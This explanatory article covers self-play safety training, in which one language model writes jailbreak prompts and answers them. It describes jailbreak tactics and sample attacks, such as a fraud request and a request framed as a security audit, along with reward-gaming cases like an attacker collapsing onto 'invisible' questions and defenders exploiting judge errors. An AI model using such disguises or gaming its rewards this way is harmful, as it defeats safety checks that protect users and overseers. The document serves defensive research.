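# Online self-play in which one language model plays both jailbreak attacker and defender

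## Jailbreaks, safety training and self-play

Self-play safety training makes a large language model harder to misuse by training it against attacks that a model keeps inventing during the process. In the version covered here, one model plays both roles: it writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, then answers that prompt. A separate judge model supplies the scores, and reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights for both roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, Self-RedTeam, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another, Safety Self-Play. Two claims accompany the method: that training one model for both roles works better than training two, and that the theory of zero-sum games (contests in which one player's gain is exactly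 the other's loss) shows what such training achieves.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as instructions for stealing someone's identity. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the harmful answer anyway, usually by making the same request in a different form. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) mentions rewording, fictional role-play and indirection. The original, undisguised request is the seed prompt. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone plants instructions that conflict with what the developer or user wants, often in a web page or email that the model reads while doing a task.

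Researchers measure a model's vulnerability by its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that obtain a harmful response. A lower rate is safer, but a model that refuses everything scores zero, so safety results should also include over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues tested an earlier defence called LLM-LAT on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the share of harmless, suspicious-sounding questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. A training scheme needs to counteract this, most simply by including harmless prompts and rewarding the model for answering them.

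### How a reward changes a language model

Formally, a language model is a policy: a rule $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that gives each possible output $y$ a probability, given the input $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Reinforcement learning samples outputs from the policy, attaches a number $r$ (the reward) to each, and shifts the weights so that better-rewarded outputs become more probable. The aim is to maximise the average reward:

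$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

For an attacker, $x$ is the seed prompt and $y$ the rewritten version. For a defender, $x$ is the attack and $y$ the reply.

A raw reward is hard to use by itself, because the same score may be good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Algorithms therefore convert rewards into advantages, which express how much better an output did than the average it is compared with. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use an algorithm called GRPO, which draws a group of outputs for the same input and computes, for output $i$,

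$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a defender gives four replies to one attack, three safe (+1 each) and one harmful (−1). The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each safe reply gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the harmful one about −1.73. The update makes the safe replies somewhat more likely and the harmful one much less likely. If all four replies are safe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Under this formula, a defender gets no training signal from an attack it always withstands, and an attacker gets none from a seed on which every attempt fails. The most useful attacks for training are those the current defender withstands only some of the time, which is much of the reason to use an attacker that improves along with the defender.

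Reward alone is a poor guide to language. A policy can drift into odd or repetitive text that happens to score well, or lose abilities that the reward does not cover. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

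where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model before training, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from it. An output that the new model produces far more readily than the old one did costs reward. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give a practical reason for it: the penalty keeps the search within human-readable text, a small corner of all possible strings. The strength takes some tuning, because a very large $\beta$ leaves the policy almost where it started.

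The reward comes from a judge, a separate model that reads the prompt and response and returns a verdict, because a training run has too many exchanges to score by hand. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard arrangement of attacker, target and judge, with an off-the-shelf content-moderation model as the judge. Some judges return yes-or-no labels and others a graded score. Paulus and colleagues instead have their judge pick the better of two outputs, because they consider language models more reliable at comparing than at grading. Both roles train on the judge's verdict, which is only a proxy for harm. The defender is therefore rewarded when the judge passes a harmful reply as safe, and the attacker is rewarded when the judge flags a harmless one.

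### Training against fixed attacks

Ordinary safety training uses a fixed set of harmful prompts, which a team collects from human testers or automated search and trains the model to refuse. When the team finds new weaknesses, it collects more prompts. Many teams now use a second language model to write the attacks. Paulus and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which a team trains the attacker against the current defender, trains the defender on the resulting attacks, and repeats both steps until the gains stop. At every stage, the side being trained faces a frozen opponent, meaning one that is not learning.

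Liu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, argue that this routine limits both players. An attacker that trains against a frozen model specialises in that model's particular weaknesses, which the next round of defence fixes. A defender that trains on a frozen set of attacks learns to recognise those attacks but remains vulnerable to new ones. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report the defender's problem in production work, where models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in datasets of limited size.

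Older evidence comes from researchers who, unlike these three groups, had no replacement to offer. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for failures in a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. They used a second copy of Gopher to write questions and a smaller classifier to flag offensive replies. Without any training for the task, the question-writer generated half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as reward and a KL penalty to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring question. At the weakest of the three penalties they tried, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it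 were invisible tended to work and training rewarded the question-writer for it.

The chatbot was never updated, so the attacker could keep earning reward from the same weakness without finding others. This only partly supports the complaint. With the strongest penalty, and the chatbot still frozen, the trained attacker's questions were about as varied and as difficult for the chatbot as those of paid human adversaries. The collapse was therefore partly due to reward maximisation itself. *Active Attacks* (2025) also emphasises this cause, since an attacker trained only to maximise a harmfulness score will exploit a few rewarding patterns and explore little else. Updating the defender is one of several ways to prevent this.

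Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a transformer, and trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. Their work is sometimes described as early self-play, and Liu and colleagues at one point call it self-play with recurrent networks. Later in the same paper, Liu and colleagues more accurately say that the attacker trained alone.

### Self-play, from board games to jailbreaks

Self-play means training against an opponent that is the learner itself or that learns alongside it. It became famous through board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a higher level by playing against itself, without any human games. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the games stay hard enough to learn from, and nobody has to collect them.

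Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. Their system, SPAG, plays a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker receives a secret target word and, without using it, tries to steer the conversation so that the defender says it unawares. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, winning if the guess is correct and losing if it is wrong. If the turns run out, the game is a tie. One model plays both roles, which differ only in the instructions in its prompt, and the two rewards always sum to zero.

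Cheng and colleagues first had their models imitate games played by GPT-4 so that they would follow the rules. Training then ran offline, because generating new long dialogues for each update would have taken too much computation. A copy of the current model played a large batch of games, and the researchers updated the model on the stored record. They did this three times and reported gains on a broad range of reasoning tests. SPAG was not designed to improve safety, but it is a precursor of Self-RedTeam because it uses one set of weights for two opposed roles and applies reinforcement learning to the outcome.

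Taboo also has two advantages over a jailbreaking game. A check for the target word decides who won, so there is no judge to make mistakes. And the two roles require much the same skill, since both players need to know a lot about the word and reason about what the other is hinting at. The roles in chess are even more alike. White and Black play on the same board with the same kinds of pieces and the same goal, so almost everything a network learns from playing one side carries over to the other.

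A jailbreak attacker disguises harmful requests, while a defender must recognise them and still help users whose requests are harmless. Behaviour that suits one role can interfere with the other. For example, when Wen and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite harmful requests as attacks, it often refused because of its safety training. Paulus and colleagues go further, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. That seems too strong, since a model can behave differently under different instructions, though it is reasonable to worry that a user could supply the attacker's instructions. Wang and colleagues instead favour using one model for both roles. They argue that separate models limit how well training can expose weaknesses specific to the defender, and that a model attacking itself finds those weaknesses directly.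 Experiments are needed to settle the disagreement.

### Three design choices

Systems that train attackers and defenders together differ in which model's weights they train, when they update those weights, and how they link the attacker's reward to the defender's. These choices are independent, and "self-play" can refer to many of the combinations.

A designer can use one model for both roles, a separate model for each, or one attacker against a population of defenders. Sharing weights between the roles avoids the need for a second model, but releasing the defender then also releases the attacker. In its announcement *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI gives this as the reason for keeping its red-teaming model separate from the models the public can use.

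Training is online when the current model generates each batch of attacks and answers and the batch feeds immediately into the next update. The alternative is to train in rounds, with one side frozen while the other learns. Rounds bring back a little of the old problem of fitting a fixed opponent, but they are short compared with the months between manual collections of attacks.

The coupling of rewards matters mostly for theory. In a zero-sum game, one can use the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, to derive a statement about how safe the defender would be. The same reasoning works for rewards that always sum to one, since subtracting a half from each makes them exact opposites. Extra rewards for one role, such as for keeping to an output format, mean the two rewards are no longer opposites. Paulus and colleagues deliberately avoid zero-sum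 rewards. They point out that if the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, and a defender trained against that learns little about jailbreaks.

| System | Described by | Weights | Updates | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | One model | Online | Zero-sum core, plus extra rewards for each role |
| Safety Self-Play | Wang and colleagues | One model | Online, with replay of past failures | Sum to one, so equivalent to zero-sum |
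| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | Two models | Both models together | Not zero-sum |
| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | Two models | In rounds, the other side frozen | Zero-sum core, plus a format reward for the attacker |
| GPT-Red | Wallace and colleagues | One attacker, many defenders | All models together | Usually not zero-sum |

Every system that uses separate attacker and defender models also differs from one-model systems in other ways. AdvGame uses different rewards and a different style of judging from Self-RedTeam, while MAGIC updates its models in rounds and gives its attacker supervised training before the game begins. If either beats Self-RedTeam on a benchmark, the reason may be the separate weights or any of these other differences.

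## How Self-RedTeam trains one model to attack and defend

In Self-RedTeam, a language model plays a batch of short games against itself, learns from the results, and plays the next batch with its updated weights. Each game is one attack and one reply. Liu and colleagues limited games to a single exchange partly because longer conversations would have needed more computing power, though the same training loop could handle them.

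### One game from start to finish

A game begins with a seed prompt, such as a plain request for ways to exploit vulnerable people for money. The training program inserts the seed into the attacker's instruction, which explains what a jailbreak is and asks for a more complex version of the request. The instruction also lists the conditions for winning: the new prompt must draw a harmful answer from the defender, a safety classifier must classify the prompt as harmful, and the prompt must stay on the seed's topic.

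The model writes a plan and then the rewritten prompt, each between its own pair of tags. The program removes the plan and passes on only the prompt. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the plan is to give the request a specific setting, and the rewritten prompt asks for an investment fraud aimed at people who have recently lost their jobs.

The same model now receives that prompt inside the defender's instruction, a generic one for an assistant answering a user's question. The instruction is to reason and then answer, with no mention of attacks, safety or a game. The defender therefore has to recognise an attack from the prompt alone, as it would in ordinary use. In the example, it reasons that legitimate recruiters do not ask applicants to invest money, and it warns the user in its answer about the signs of such a scam.

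The judge is WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters. It reads the rewritten prompt and the defender's response, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. A fixed formula converts these labels into a reward for each role. After scoring every game in the batch, the program updates the shared weights using both the attacker's and the defender's outputs.

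### Reasoning that the opponent cannot see

Chain of thought is the text a model writes to reason through a problem before answering. In Self-RedTeam, it is hidden from both the opponent and the judge, WildGuard. The attacker's plan must be hidden because it would reveal to the defender that the prompt was an attack. Hiding the defender's reasoning doesn't affect the attacker, which has already made its only move, but it does affect the scoring, because WildGuard receives only the final answer.

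Training still changes the reasoning. The model generates the reasoning and the answer as one continuous text, and the reward at the end applies to all of it, so plans that tend to precede successful attacks become more common. But the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, so a defender could work through harmful details there without penalty, as long as its final answer was safe. A developer who planned to show users the reasoning would need to check it separately.

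The starting models were ordinary chat models that did not format their outputs this way. Liu and colleagues took the format from DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and added a reward for following it. After about 25 training steps, fewer than 10% of the model's outputs broke the format. The researchers also trained a version without hidden reasoning. Its attacks were less varied, and on Llama it refused far more harmless prompts.

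### Harmless seeds and the four-way split

To guard against over-refusal, half of the seeds are harmless but imitate the form of harmful ones. For example, Liu and colleagues contrast a request for a program that deletes government files with a request for one that reads public government files. For a harmless seed, the attacker is instead told to write a prompt that resembles a jailbreak but has no harmful intent. The defender then practices answering questions that only look suspicious.

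This second instruction does not fully match the reward. Under the instruction, the attacker's goal is to trick the defender into a harmful response, and any harmless response, which would include a refusal, counts as a loss. But the attacker earns a higher reward when the defender refuses a harmless prompt than when it answers properly. Since the updates are based on the reward, training can teach the attacker to provoke refusals even though this is not part of its instruction.

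The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The rest go straight to the defender, which gives four equal groups of prompts:

| | Rewritten by the attacker | Left as they are |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful seeds | 25%: practice against disguised requests | 25%: practice at refusing plain harmful requests |
| Harmless seeds | 25%: practice at answering suspicious-looking questions | 25%: practice at answering plain questions |

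The split keeps the defender from getting worse at plain prompts as it improves on unusual ones. It also means half of the defender's practice comes from a fixed dataset, as in conventional safety training. For every 100 seeds, the model writes 50 attacks and 100 answers, whereas a defender training alone on the same seeds would write only the 100 answers.

### The reward

The two players compete over harm and refusal. The harm term depends only on the defender's response:

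$$R_D^{\text{harm}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the response is harmless} \\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if the response is harmful} \end{cases}$$

The refusal term also depends on the prompt. The defender should refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones:

$$R_D^{\text{refusal}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one} \\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if it answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one} \end{cases}$$

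The attacker receives the negative of both terms, so this part of the game is zero-sum. WildGuard labels the prompt based on the text the defender received, so the label can differ from that of the original seed.

Liu and colleagues give the sizes of the rewards as symbols, without numbers. Setting both $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ to 1 for illustration gives these totals for the eight possible combinations of labels:

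| Prompt | Response | Refusal? | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Yes | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless | No | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | No | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Yes | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
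| Harmless | Harmful | Yes | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | No | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Harmful responses that are also refusals should be rare. They would include a reply that declines a request and then supplies the material anyway.

The defender scores highest for the intended behaviors, which are refusing a harmful prompt and giving a harmless answer to a harmless prompt. But when WildGuard labels a prompt harmless, a harmful answer earns the defender 0, the same as a polite refusal, because the credit for answering cancels the penalty for harmful content. This can happen when an attack is disguised well enough that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless but still labels the answer harmful.

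The tie comes from setting $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ equal. The harmful answer earns $r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{harm}}$ and the refusal earns $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$. When the defender cannot find an answer to a well-disguised attack that is both useful and safe, it therefore earns more by refusing if $r_{\text{harm}}$ is larger, and more by answering harmfully if $r_{\text{refusal}}$ is larger. Anyone reusing the method would want $r_{\text{harm}}$ to be clearly larger.

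Training compares outputs with one another, so if the defender averages 1.5 across the batch, an output that scores 0 is below average and becomes less likely. If the harmful answer and the unnecessary refusal scored the same, training would discourage them equally.

On a harmful prompt, the defender earns 2 for refusing but 0 for a harmless reply that the judge does not count as a refusal. Liu and colleagues describe the warning about job scams as a helpful refusal, but it never plainly declines the request. If WildGuard labelled it an answer, the defender would lose the refusal term and score 0. The researchers introduced this term to encourage nuanced responses over blanket refusals. It discourages refusing everything, because half of the prompts are harmless, but on harmful prompts it favours a clear refusal. The method's safety theorem assumes a simpler reward, under which a plain refusal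 always scores zero.

### Extra rewards for format and faithfulness

The full rewards include two further terms that do not cancel between the players:

$$R_D = R_D^{\text{harm}} + R_D^{\text{refusal}} + R_D^{\text{format}}$$

$$R_A = -R_D^{\text{harm}} - R_D^{\text{refusal}} + R_A^{\text{format}} + R_A^{\text{faithful}}$$

Each role gains $r_{\text{format}}$ if the program can separate its output into reasoning and answer, and loses the same amount otherwise. The attacker also gains $r_{\text{revision}}$ if its rewritten prompt keeps the seed's harmful or harmless label, and loses that amount otherwise.

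Without the faithfulness term, the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful request, because it gains more from a harmful answer to a harmful prompt than from the defender's worst likely mistake on a harmless one. The defender would then see few harmless prompts disguised as harmful ones and could drift towards refusing too much.

Whether the term is strong enough depends on the defender. Suppose all the reward values are 1, and leave out the format term. If the attacker keeps a harmless seed harmless, it gets +1 when the defender refuses and −1 when the defender answers properly. If it makes the seed harmful, it gets +1 when the defender gives a harmful answer and −3 when the defender refuses. Against a defender that never refuses harmless prompts, changing the seed gives the attacker a higher expected reward if the defender would answer the harmful version harmfully more than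 half the time. The incentive to change the seed is therefore strongest early in training and fades as the defender improves, but it would persist against a weak defender that never learns.

If the attacker disguises a harmful seed so well that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless, it loses the faithfulness reward and earns nothing from the game, even if the defender gives a harmful answer. With the same values, its total is −1, compared with +3 when WildGuard labels the prompt harmful and the defender gives a harmful answer. Training therefore steers the attacker towards prompts that WildGuard can identify as harmful but that still get harmful answers from the defender. This helps keep the labels reliable, but gives the defender less practice against disguises that would fool a classifier like WildGuard.

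The faithfulness term compares only the two labels. The attacker's instruction also requires the new prompt to stay on the seed's topic, but the reward doesn't check this. An attacker could replace a request about theft with one about disinformation and still count as faithful, as long as both requests were harmful.

The same rules penalise an attacker that refuses to attack. If the model outputs a refusal instead of rewriting a harmful seed, the defender receives that refusal as its prompt. WildGuard would presumably label the text harmless, and the defender could easily reply safely. The attacker would then lose both game terms and the faithfulness reward, for a total of −3, its worst result on a harmful seed in ordinary play.

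### From rewards to advantages

Liu and colleagues use the REINFORCE++ algorithm to update the model based on its rewards. Like GRPO, it works without a critic, a second network trained to predict the reward. GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, while REINFORCE++ can draw one output per prompt and compare it with the rest of the batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which introduced the algorithm, tested both on general chat training. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one output per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. GRPO also drifted further from the starting model, which may mean it was exploiting flaws in the reward model.

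Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one. For the token at position $t$ in an output by role $P$ (attacker or defender), the advantage before normalisation is

$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

$T$ is the position of the last token, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ is the output before it. The input $x$ includes the instruction for the role. The reference model is the model before training, and the sum is the KL penalty. All tokens in an output share the same reward, but each token's penalty includes any drift from the reference model from that position to the end. An early token has a larger penalty because it can lead the rest of the output away from what the reference model would write.

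Self-RedTeam sets $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the penalty mild. Suppose the logarithm averages 0.1 over a 300-token answer, meaning the trained model is typically about 10% more likely than the original to choose each token. The logarithms sum to 30, so the penalty on the first token is $0.01 \times 30 = 0.3$. A defender that earned 2 from the game would have an advantage of 1.7 at the first token and almost 2 at the last.

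The program then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_{P,t} = \frac{A_{P,t} - \text{mean}(A_P)}{\text{std}(A_P) + \epsilon_{\text{std}}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\text{std}}$ prevents division by zero. The mean and standard deviation cover all the outputs for one role in the batch.

Self-RedTeam compares rewards across the batch, so the defender gets a positive advantage for withstanding an attack even if it always withstands that attack, provided that it loses some other game in the batch. Under GRPO, such an attack would give the defender no training signal. Suppose the defender earns +2 in 95% of its games and −2 in the rest. Ignoring the KL penalty, the mean reward is 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each win gets an advantage of about +0.23 and each loss about −4.36. As the defender improves, wins get a smaller advantage and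 losses a more negative one.

The drawback is that the algorithm does not adjust for how hard each prompt is. If the rewards are equal, a correct answer to an easy question gets the same advantage as a correct answer to a difficult attack, even though the first may only reinforce what the model already does.

### Why each role needs its own average

Standard REINFORCE++ uses one mean and standard deviation for all prompts in a batch, as described in *RULE* (2025), a paper on making models forget selected information. Liu and colleagues compute them separately for the attacker and the defender, and report that this was particularly important for good performance.

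For example, suppose the model plays four games with harmful prompts and only the third attack succeeds. Without the KL penalty and the extra reward terms, the attacker's rewards are −2, −2, 2, −2 and the defender's are 2, 2, −2, 2. All eight rewards together have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while the attacker's rewards alone have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of about 1.73.

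| Game | Attacker's reward | Attacker's advantage, pooled | Attacker's advantage, separate | Defender's advantage, pooled | Defender's advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −0.58 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −0.58 | +1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | +1.73 | −1 | −1.73 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −0.58 | +1 | +0.58 |

With pooled averages, the successful attack gets no more weight than each failure. The attacker's advantages add up to −2, so the update mostly pushes the model away from the attacks it tried, because the attacker is losing. With separate averages, each role's advantages add up to zero. The successful attack then gets three times the weight of each failed one, and the defender's one mistake gets three times the weight of each successful defense.

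The four-way split of prompts would make pooling worse, because the defender also answers prompts that the attacker did not rewrite. If the example included four of these prompts as well, and the defender handled them all correctly for +2 each, the pooled mean would rise to about 0.67. Each failed attack would then get an advantage of −1.41 and the successful one only +0.71, so a failure would count for twice as much as a success. With separate averages, the attacker's advantages would not change.

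In theory, shifting all of one role's rewards by the same amount should not change the direction of learning, because the effects would cancel out if the model sampled every possible attack in proportion to its probability. A real batch contains only a small sample, so the shift affects only the attacks in it and adds noise to the update. Pooling also makes the size of this noise depend on which role is winning. This is hard to avoid here because the roles have opposite rewards in the competition and only the attacker has a faithfulness term.

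### Limiting the size of each update

The update minimises the following loss:

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{P,t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{P,t}\hat{A}_{P,t},\; \text{clip}(\rho_{P,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{P,t}\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_{P,t}$ is the probability of the token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the batch. It starts at 1 and changes as training updates the weights on each minibatch. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

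Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2. For a token in the successful attack, with an advantage of +1.73, making the token more likely improves the loss until its probability has risen by 20%, after which the clipped term is constant. For a token in a failed attack, making it less likely stops improving the loss once its probability has fallen by 20%. The limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors, so if an earlier update made a token from a failed attack more likely, the loss still applies its full correction.

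Clipping limits how much one batch of games can change the model, while the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original version over the whole run.

The expectation covers tokens from both roles, so attacker and defender contribute to the same weight update. An update that teaches the model to disguise attacks better may therefore also change how it answers questions.

### Supervised training on the model's own answers

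The game rewards answers for being safe and appropriate, but not for being detailed, interesting or pleasant to read, so a one-line reply to a harmless question gets the same reward as a thorough one. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model on the game alone, its average reply on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, shrank to about a quarter of its former length.

Their main method therefore adds supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The starting model writes these examples itself, which is called self-distillation. The researchers had it answer, in its normal style, 15,000 harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and 15,000 general prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset of chat requests.

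These answers lacked the reasoning section that the game requires. In a new session, the researchers showed the model each prompt with its answer and asked it to write reasoning that might have led to that answer. They combined each prompt, reasoning and answer into a training example, then used classifiers to remove examples with harmful content or mistaken refusals, less than 3% of the total. Because the model wrote the reasoning after the answer, the reasoning is a plausible reconstruction and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Training on it still teaches the model to combine the new format with its old conversational style.

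The supervised loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the reconstructed reasoning with the original answer. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce the example. At each step, the program adds the gradients from this loss to those from the game and applies them in a single update, so there is no separate phase in which the model could forget what it learned from the other task.

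The KL penalty also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, but only on outputs from the game. The supervised examples do the same for general chat requests that never appear in the game. Since the model writes its own answers for these examples, the method does not need a stronger model or human writers. It also cannot teach the model to converse better than it did at the start, except by chance.

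All the supervised prompts are harmless and the filter removes mistaken refusals, so these examples also encourage the model to answer. A fair test of self-play must therefore give the same data to the defender that trains alone.

### Models, data and computing time

Liu and colleagues trained five models, all small by the standards of commercial systems. Three were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other two were Llama 3.1 8B and an "abliterated" copy of it, with most of its tendency to refuse removed. The first experiments used the abliterated copy because the attacker had to write harmful prompts rather than refuse. Later experiments started from the ordinary chat models, which is closer to how a developer would use the method because those models have already had safety training.

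Self-RedTeam's seeds were 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The full dataset contains 262,000 prompts with responses, including both plain requests and jailbreaks based on tactics that real chatbot users have tried. Liu and colleagues kept the ready-made jailbreaks for testing, so the disguised prompts the defender practiced on came from the model's own attacks.

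Training updated all of the model's weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell gradually from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-8}$ over 300 steps. Outputs could be up to 2,048 tokens long. The researchers report that they moved from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient or weight of the supervised loss.

Runs took roughly two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 chips. An earlier version of the paper reports 10 to 15 hours on older hardware, with four A100 chips for the model and four L40 chips for the judge. Using one model for both roles saves memory.

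Writing attacks during training takes extra time compared with training a defender on fixed prompts:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender alone | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Defender alone, with supervised examples | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play, with supervised examples | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

Without supervised examples, self-play took 44% to 47% longer, close to the 50% increase in the number of outputs. With supervised examples, it took about 15% longer on Qwen and slightly less time on Llama. Self-play involves everything the other run does plus the attacks, so it cannot itself have shortened the Llama run. Differences of this size probably reflect variation in output length or machine performance.

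## How Safety Self-Play uses a graded judge and a store of past failures

Safety Self-Play also trains one model to attack and defend, but its judge grades each response on a five-point scale instead of giving yes-or-no labels. The method stores failures and returns to them later, whereas Self-RedTeam uses each attack for one update and then discards it.

A game begins with a harmful goal. The attacker is instructed to write a strategy and then a single attack prompt, each in its own tags, and the defender answers the prompt. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the goal was to explain how to get into a secure facility. The attacker presented the request as part of a security audit, and the defender replied with a detailed guide.

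### A score from 1 to 5

The judge is a separate language model whose instructions include the rules on prohibited use for the model in training. It considers how far the response serves the user's prohibited aim and how seriously it breaks the rules. A refusal or a safe redirection scores 1, and a response that fully delivers what the user wanted, such as the guide to the secure facility, scores 5. The score sets both rewards:

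$$r^{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score} - 1}{4}, \qquad r^{\text{def}} = \frac{5 - \text{score}}{4}$$

A score of 2, for example, gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The two rewards always sum to one, and Safety Self-Play adds no separate rewards for format or faithfulness, so it is closer to the games the theory describes than Self-RedTeam is.

Grades can help train an attacker that rarely succeeds. Suppose it tries four attacks on one goal and the responses score 1, 1, 2 and 1. A yes-or-no judge would probably label all four responses safe, so GRPO would provide no training signal. With grades, the third attack gets a reward of 0.25 and the others get 0, so GRPO would give the third an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58.

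The attacker would get the same advantages if the third attack had scored 5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. A small error by the judge could therefore have as much influence as a real success. This matters if Paulus and colleagues are right that language models are worse at grading than at comparing.

For a harmful prompt, Self-RedTeam's reward favours a clear refusal, whereas Safety Self-Play's scale can give full reward to a warning that steers the user towards something safe.

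### One objective for both roles

Wang and colleagues combine the two rewards in one objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{G}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid G)}\big[\lambda\, r^{\text{att}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)}\big[r^{\text{def}}\big]\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $p$ the attack and $y$ the response. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker's reward counts relative to the defender's, but the researchers don't give its value.

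The objective only makes sense if each role learns from its own reward. Since $r^{\text{att}} = 1 - r^{\text{def}}$, the total for one game is

$$\lambda\, r^{\text{att}} + r^{\text{def}} = \lambda + (1 - \lambda)\, r^{\text{def}}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the total reward is always 1, so a model trained on it would learn nothing. With $\lambda$ below 1, a safe response would increase the reward for both roles, and the attacker would learn to write attacks that fail. The program therefore has to apply the attacker's reward only to the text of the attack and the defender's only to the text of the response. $\lambda$ then controls how strongly attacks influence the shared update.

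The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, which Wang and colleagues don't name. If the algorithm divides each role's rewards by their standard deviation, as Self-RedTeam's does, $\lambda$ has no effect. Halving every attacker reward also halves the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. $\lambda$ would have to be applied after that step to make a difference. They don't mention a KL penalty either, so anyone reproducing the method would have to make these choices themselves.

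### What goes into the store

A defender can learn to resist one kind of disguise, then lose that ability while training against the next. When Wang and colleagues trained without a store of past failures, the two rewards oscillated around 0.5, which they attribute to this kind of forgetting. To address it, they adapted experience replay, an established technique in which a learner keeps past experience and trains on it again.

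The store has a separate half for each role. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the program stores the goal so the model can try a new attack for it later. If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the program stores the attack.

| Score | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward | Stored item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Goal |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Goal |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
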